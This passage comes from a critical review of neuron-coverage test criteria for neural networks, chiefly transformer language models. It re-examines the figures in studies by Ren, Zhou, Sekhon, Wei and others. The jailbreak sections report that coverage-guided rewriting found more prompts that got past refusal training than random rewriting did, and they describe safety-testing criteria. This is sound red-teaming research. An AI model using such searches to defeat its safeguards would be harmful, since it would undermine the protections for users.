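| Dong and colleagues | Output range, top-k, surprise | 100 networks |
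| *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* | Output range, top-k, surprise | 60 suites of each size, 6 combinations of network and dataset |
| Yuan and colleagues | Output range, top-k, surprise, NLC | 6 image classifiers, 2 image generators |
| Usman and colleagues | Output range, top-k, MC/DC-style | 6 suites for variety, 7 for each type of defect |
| Kim and colleagues | NLC | 6 image classifiers, 101 mutants |

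None of these studies tested t-way combinations or path criteria. Almost all the evidence for them comes from researchers who proposed them or a competing criterion. For instance, Xie and colleagues found that coverage under their own NPC criteria rose more steadily with the number of errors than coverage under earlier criteria, but no other group in the table checked this.

The MC/DC-style criteria are in much the same position. Usman and colleagues included them and noted that earlier evaluations had not, but their co-author Youcheng Sun was also lead author of the paper that proposed these criteria. Their results were hardly favourable, so there is little reason to suspect bias. However, they applied the criteria to feature maps in small digit-recognition networks, and the original criteria for pairs of single neurons have not been independently evaluated.

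Part of the reason is the computation SS coverage requires, which led Yuan and colleagues to leave it out. They left out NPC because it requires access to a network's weights and doesn't work for networks that generate images. They also doubt that SS coverage suits modern networks in principle. These networks usually contain normalisation steps that keep neuron values centred near zero, so a neuron may be positive for about half of all inputs and negative for the rest. If neurons switch independently, the chance that two images differ in exactly one neuron of a 100-neuron layer is then about 8 in 10²⁹, even smaller than at the lower switching rates considered earlier.

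## The criteria applied to transformer language models

Nearly all the experiments so far used image networks. Language models use a different design, the transformer, which takes texts of varying length. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, which it passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which adds information from other tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Encoder models such as BERT process a whole text, often to classify it. Decoder models such as Llama-2 generate text one token at a time, and encoder-decoder models such as T5 take one text as input and generate another.

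A neuron in a transformer has a separate value for every token. Before computing coverage, a tester therefore has to decide which values count as neurons and how to merge the values for different tokens.

### Choosing the neurons and merging the tokens

Ren and colleagues count four sets of values in each block as neurons: the combined outputs of the attention layer's parallel parts (its heads), the attention layer's final output, the feed-forward layer's intermediate activations and the feed-forward layer's final output. In BERT these sets have 768, 768, 3,072 and 768 values, for a total of 5,376 neurons per block and 64,512 across its 12 blocks. The count excludes the intermediate values the model uses to calculate how much weight to give one token when processing another.

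Only the feed-forward layer's intermediate activations have passed through an activation function. Values in the other three sets can be positive or negative. An "inactive" neuron in a ReLU network outputs zero, but in these sets it has a negative value, which affects later layers as much as a positive one. This weakens the case for any criterion based on signs, including SS coverage.

To get one value per neuron, Ren and colleagues average its output over all the tokens in a text. This gives a stable figure for the whole text, but it can hide a strong response to a single word, and the result depends on text length. For example, a neuron that outputs 0.1, 0.2, 2.0 and 0.1 on four tokens has an average of 0.6, so it counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.75. In a text of 40 tokens with the same peak and 0.1 everywhere else, the average falls to about 0.15.

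Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, instead read the values at the last token of the prompt, where a decoder model can draw on the whole prompt. (This is not the team that proposed contribution coverage.) They also measured coverage at tokens the model generated afterwards. In the three larger of their four models, the difference in coverage between attack prompts and harmless paraphrases shrank as the answer went on, so they recommend measuring at the last prompt token. Coverage measured there doesn't include anything the model computes while writing its answer.

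MNCOVER, from *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022), treats every value at every position in the text as a separate neuron. It also counts the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each other token. For BERT with texts of up to 128 tokens, this gives about 1.3 million word-level neurons (the paper prints 0.1 million, which omits the multiplication by 13 layers) and 2.4 million attention weights. Adding one word at the front of a sentence moves all the others to new positions, so it can cover many new neurons and attention weights without changing the meaning.

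### Adversarial texts against harmless noise

Ren and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies. Their models range from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters (trained weights and biases), to Llama-2, with 7 billion, and include BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. The study covers four classification tasks (news topics, film reviews, duplicate questions and whether one sentence follows from another) and two generation tasks, translation and summarisation.

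The study tested seven criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, neuron boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causality-aware coverage, NLC, and NLC+, a version of NLC that updates the score only when it rises. Only causality-aware coverage links neurons in different layers. The study left out t-way combinations, SS coverage, path coverage and NPC, mostly because they require too much computation, so it provides almost no evidence about the criteria closest to MC/DC and path testing.

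In the main experiment, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, split equally among the classes. They made two altered versions of the set, each the same size as the original. One contained adversarial texts, such as a question in which changing "medicine" to "medicwne" changed the model's answer. The other contained texts with noise that left the answer unchanged, such as "Htow" for "How". The table shows how much coverage rose, on a scale from 0 to 1, after they added each version to the original texts.

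| Criterion | Decoder: noise | Decoder: adversarial | Encoder: noise | Encoder: adversarial | Encoder-decoder: noise | Encoder-decoder: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, t = 0.75 | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Neuron boundary | 0.216 | 0.221 | 0.193 | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.199 |
| Strong activation | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.194 | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.209 |
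| Causality-aware | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

On decoder models, adversarial texts raised boundary coverage by 0.221, and noise that caused no errors raised it by 0.216. The increase from adversarial texts is therefore little evidence that boundary coverage detects errors. The largest difference in the table is for neuron coverage, also on decoder models, where adversarial texts added about twice as much as noise.

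Much of the rise in boundary coverage may come from the number of tests alone. The original texts already had a boundary coverage of 45% to 50% on Llama-2, BERT and T5, far more than most image networks in *DeepGauge*. Sampling could produce this figure if the ranges came from a set about as large as the test suite. If 5,000 texts set a neuron's range and the tests are another 5,000 from the same source, the largest of the 10,000 values is equally likely to be in either set, so the tests exceed the upper bound half the time. With 10,000 ordinary tests, they would exceed it two times in three, a rise of about 17 percentage points. Ren and colleagues mention samples of 1,000 and 5,000 inputs for such choices but don't say which set the ranges. Adding 5,000 new, unaltered texts would have shown how much of the rise depends on the alterations.

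The paper gives the average advantage of adversarial texts over noise as 0.32% in its abstract and main finding, but as 0.28% in its results. The 0.28% follows from the paper's stated totals for all criteria and settings, 2.849 for adversarial texts and 2.757 for noise. However, the individual entries add up to only 1.596 and 1.520, an average advantage of 0.23 percentage points. All three averages are tiny, so the discrepancy doesn't change the paper's conclusion.

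Ren and colleagues also ran paired t-tests on five subsamples per setting to check whether the advantage was consistent. They left out seven of the 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model type because coverage didn't change. The advantage was significant at the 5% level in 16 of the remaining 26. It was never significant for NLC or NLC+, whose scores can fall when similar texts are added or depend on the order of the texts. Ren and colleagues describe boundary coverage on encoder-decoder models as only just missing significance (p = 0.064), but in that case noise raised coverage more than adversarial texts did. The significant results show that the advantage is fairly consistent, but they don't show that it's large enough to be useful.

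### Variety of texts and classes

The criteria did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with an equally large set of slightly altered copies of a small sample, and with a larger set of such copies. They define the sample as a tenth of the originals, but their explanation puts it at 100 texts. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage and the smaller set of copies the lowest. Kim and colleagues dispute this kind of ranking for images.

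The expected order held in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on generation tasks. The paper gives the total as 44 of 56, but these counts add up to 44 of 55. Most of the failures came from NLC, NLC+ and neuron coverage at low thresholds. For instance, BERT had 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 on all three sets.

Comparing the two sets of equal size avoids most of the dispute about rankings. On the classification tasks, the originals had higher coverage than the altered copies in 30 of 33 configurations and tied in the other three. On Llama-2, boundary coverage was 0.450 for the originals and 0.263 for the copies. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for a CIFAR-10 network, where noisy copies of 100 images added more boundary coverage than 10,000 different photographs. The kind of noise may explain the difference, since changing a few letters or words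 probably disturbs a language model less than noise across a whole image does an image network.

To test the effect of class variety, Ren and colleagues compared three sets of texts: 2,500 from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. On Llama-2, doubling the number of texts from one class raised boundary coverage only from 0.313 to 0.327, while the set with two classes reached 0.450. Coverage here evidently depends on more than the number of tests. But Ren and colleagues had fine-tuned these models (trained them further) to separate the same classes, so texts from different classes should produce different neuron values.

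### Generating and filtering tests

Ren and colleagues also generated tests by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. From 1,000 texts, they made 10,000 new ones, either at random or by coverage-guided fuzzing. They counted the adversarial texts for classification tasks and, for generation tasks, measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text.

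| Guidance | Adversarial texts | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 1,589 | −7.11% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | −7.56% |
| Neuron boundary | 1,815 | −7.94% |
| Strong activation | 1,801 | −7.61% |
| All three | 2,045 | −10.65% |

Guidance by all three criteria raised the share of adversarial texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives this gain as 3.35%, which matches nothing in the results, but the abstract and results section both give 4.56%. Neuron coverage alone yielded only 15 more adversarial texts than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

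Ren and colleagues attribute the gain from combining the three criteria to the different aspects of behaviour they capture. But strong activation coverage can't rise unless boundary coverage rises too, because boundary coverage includes the same upper regions. Adding strong activation coverage to the other two criteria therefore can't change which texts the search keeps.

The random baseline also altered only the original texts, while the guided search could build up changes by altering texts it had already changed, as in the fuzzing loop of Yuan and colleagues. A fairer baseline would keep some altered texts at random and alter them again. The search guided by all three criteria took about 265 seconds for classification and more than two hours for generation, and random changes might have found more errors if given the same time.

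Sekhon and colleagues designed MNCOVER to make test suites smaller. It divides each value's range into sections, as k-multisection coverage does, but counts only important words and word pairs. They identify these by inserting a trainable filter after the model's input layer and training it to preserve the model's predictions while letting through as little as possible. They then used CheckList, a tool that builds tests from templates, to generate 1,500 tests for each of 23 kinds of sentence change, and discarded tests that added too little coverage.

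This removed about 63% of the tests for both BERT and RoBERTa. Sekhon and colleagues report that the share of remaining tests that exposed a failure rose by an average of 13.78 percentage points on BERT and 7.29 on RoBERTa. These figures use the best of ten filter settings for each kind of change. Averaged over all ten, the share rose by 1.55 points on BERT and fell by 1.85 on RoBERTa. The best of ten random selections would also have a higher share of failures than the full set. The filter for important words made little difference, since without it the best settings raised the share by 13.51 points on BERT and 6.68 on RoBERTa.

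Choosing extra training data with MNCOVER also did not clearly improve accuracy over choosing it at random. On film reviews, accuracy was 90.41% with MNCOVER and 90.45% with random choice. On duplicate questions, it was 91.03% with MNCOVER and 90.96% with random choice.

### Coverage of jailbreak prompts

Other studies replace adversarial texts with jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model produce harmful answers that its developers trained it to refuse. Zhou and colleagues tested five criteria on OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B. They ruled out k-multisection and boundary coverage because finding each neuron's range over all the training data would take too long. Storing the internal values for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes.

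The table shows the average relative rise, in percent, in coverage of the attention layers after 500 prompts of one kind were added to 1,500 everyday questions. TensorFuzz coverage counts clusters of similar layer outputs.

| Criterion | Paraphrased questions | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2 | 6.2 | 15.2 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5 | 11.3 | 17.4 |
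| Top-k patterns | 33.0 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| TensorFuzz | 24.1 | 23.3 | 45.9 |
| NLC | 2.8 | 1.7 | 44.0 |

Zhou and colleagues prefer neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage, which gave the most stable results across models. Top-k patterns are useless here because nearly every prompt counted as new. Adding 500 prompts to 1,500, an increase of a third, raised the number of patterns by 33%.

The higher coverage of jailbreak prompts doesn't show that the criteria respond to harm. Jailbreak prompts often use elaborate templates that look nothing like everyday questions, which Zhou and colleagues suggest as a reason for the higher coverage. Their coverage was also higher on OPT and Pythia, which had no safety training. Harmless requests in the same templates would have been a useful control.

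Their test of guided generation has a better baseline than Ren and colleagues' test. Both versions rewrote jailbreak prompts in the same way. The only difference was that the guided version continued with the prompt that raised coverage most, while the baseline continued with a random one. By the fifth round, the guided version had 32 successful prompts and the baseline had 12. This is direct evidence that coverage can help a search, although it comes from one model and five starting prompts.

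### Criteria built on internal representations

Some recent criteria replace neurons with larger features of a model's internal state. *LeCov* (2024) describes the output of each attention head by its mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis, and divides the range of each statistic into sections. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an internal state with a small number of active features from a large set. The paper measures how many task-relevant features a dataset covers, and uses this to choose training data rather than tests.

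*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines criteria specifically for safety testing. The method runs 100 harmful prompts through a model and finds the 64 directions along which its internal states vary most. A test covers a direction if the internal state it produces lies far enough along that direction. Other criteria in the set divide each direction into sections, group states into clusters, or count pairs of directions that a single prompt covers. The 64 directions form 2,016 pairs, whereas the neurons in a layer of 4,096 form more than eight million. Unlike two-way combination coverage, the pairwise criterion counts only the case where the values along both directions are high.

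Wei and colleagues tested these criteria by adding different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful requests. The table gives the average percentage change for their six criteria and for five older neuron criteria on two collections of harmful prompts.

| Added prompts | SorryBench: new criteria | SorryBench: neuron criteria | ORBench: new criteria | ORBench: neuron criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
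| More harmful requests | 5.8 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| Reworded requests | 1.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8 | 21.6 | 2.7 | 43.3 |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 12.9 |

The neuron criteria rose most for harmless prompts, which contribute nothing to a safety test. Plain neuron coverage hardly rose, but only because it was already close to 100%. When Wei and colleagues used coverage to pick half the batches from a pool in which half the prompts were useless, the neuron criteria did worse than random choice would have. At the halfway point, the score for valid prompts on SorryBench was 25% for the neuron criteria and 70% for the new criteria.

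The new criteria ignore harmless prompts partly because their directions come only from harmful ones, which also limits what they can measure. When the test prompts came from kinds of harm missing from the initial 100, the average of the cluster and pairwise criteria was 34% lower. Wei and colleagues see this as evidence that the criteria track specific concepts, and count it as a strength. But a tester who adds prompts about a danger nobody had thought of could gain little coverage from them. The thresholds also still matter, since the original requests already covered all the pairs on Qwen-2.5.

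### How far the tested models lie behind

Ren and colleagues tested models from 2018 and 2019 and one model family from 2023. The largest model in any of these experiments is Gemma-2, with 27 billion parameters, while Wei and colleagues used models with 7 and 13 billion. Modern language models have up to hundreds of billions of parameters, and the leading models in December 2026 are several generations newer than any tested here. Outside researchers usually can't compute these criteria on the leading models because the companies that make them don't release the weights.

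Ren and colleagues found similar results for models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters, and conclude that the criteria are no less valid for the larger models in this range. They cut texts off at 128 or 256 tokens, whereas current models read long documents, reason at length before answering and use other software. Averaging over thousands of tokens would hide even more of what happens at any single token.

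Many newer models also send each token through only some of their feed-forward neurons, a design called mixture of experts. A neuron may then have no value for a token, which is different from having a low value. Testers would have to decide how to average such a neuron's values, and whether a group of neurons that never ran should count as untested, as an unexecuted line of code does.
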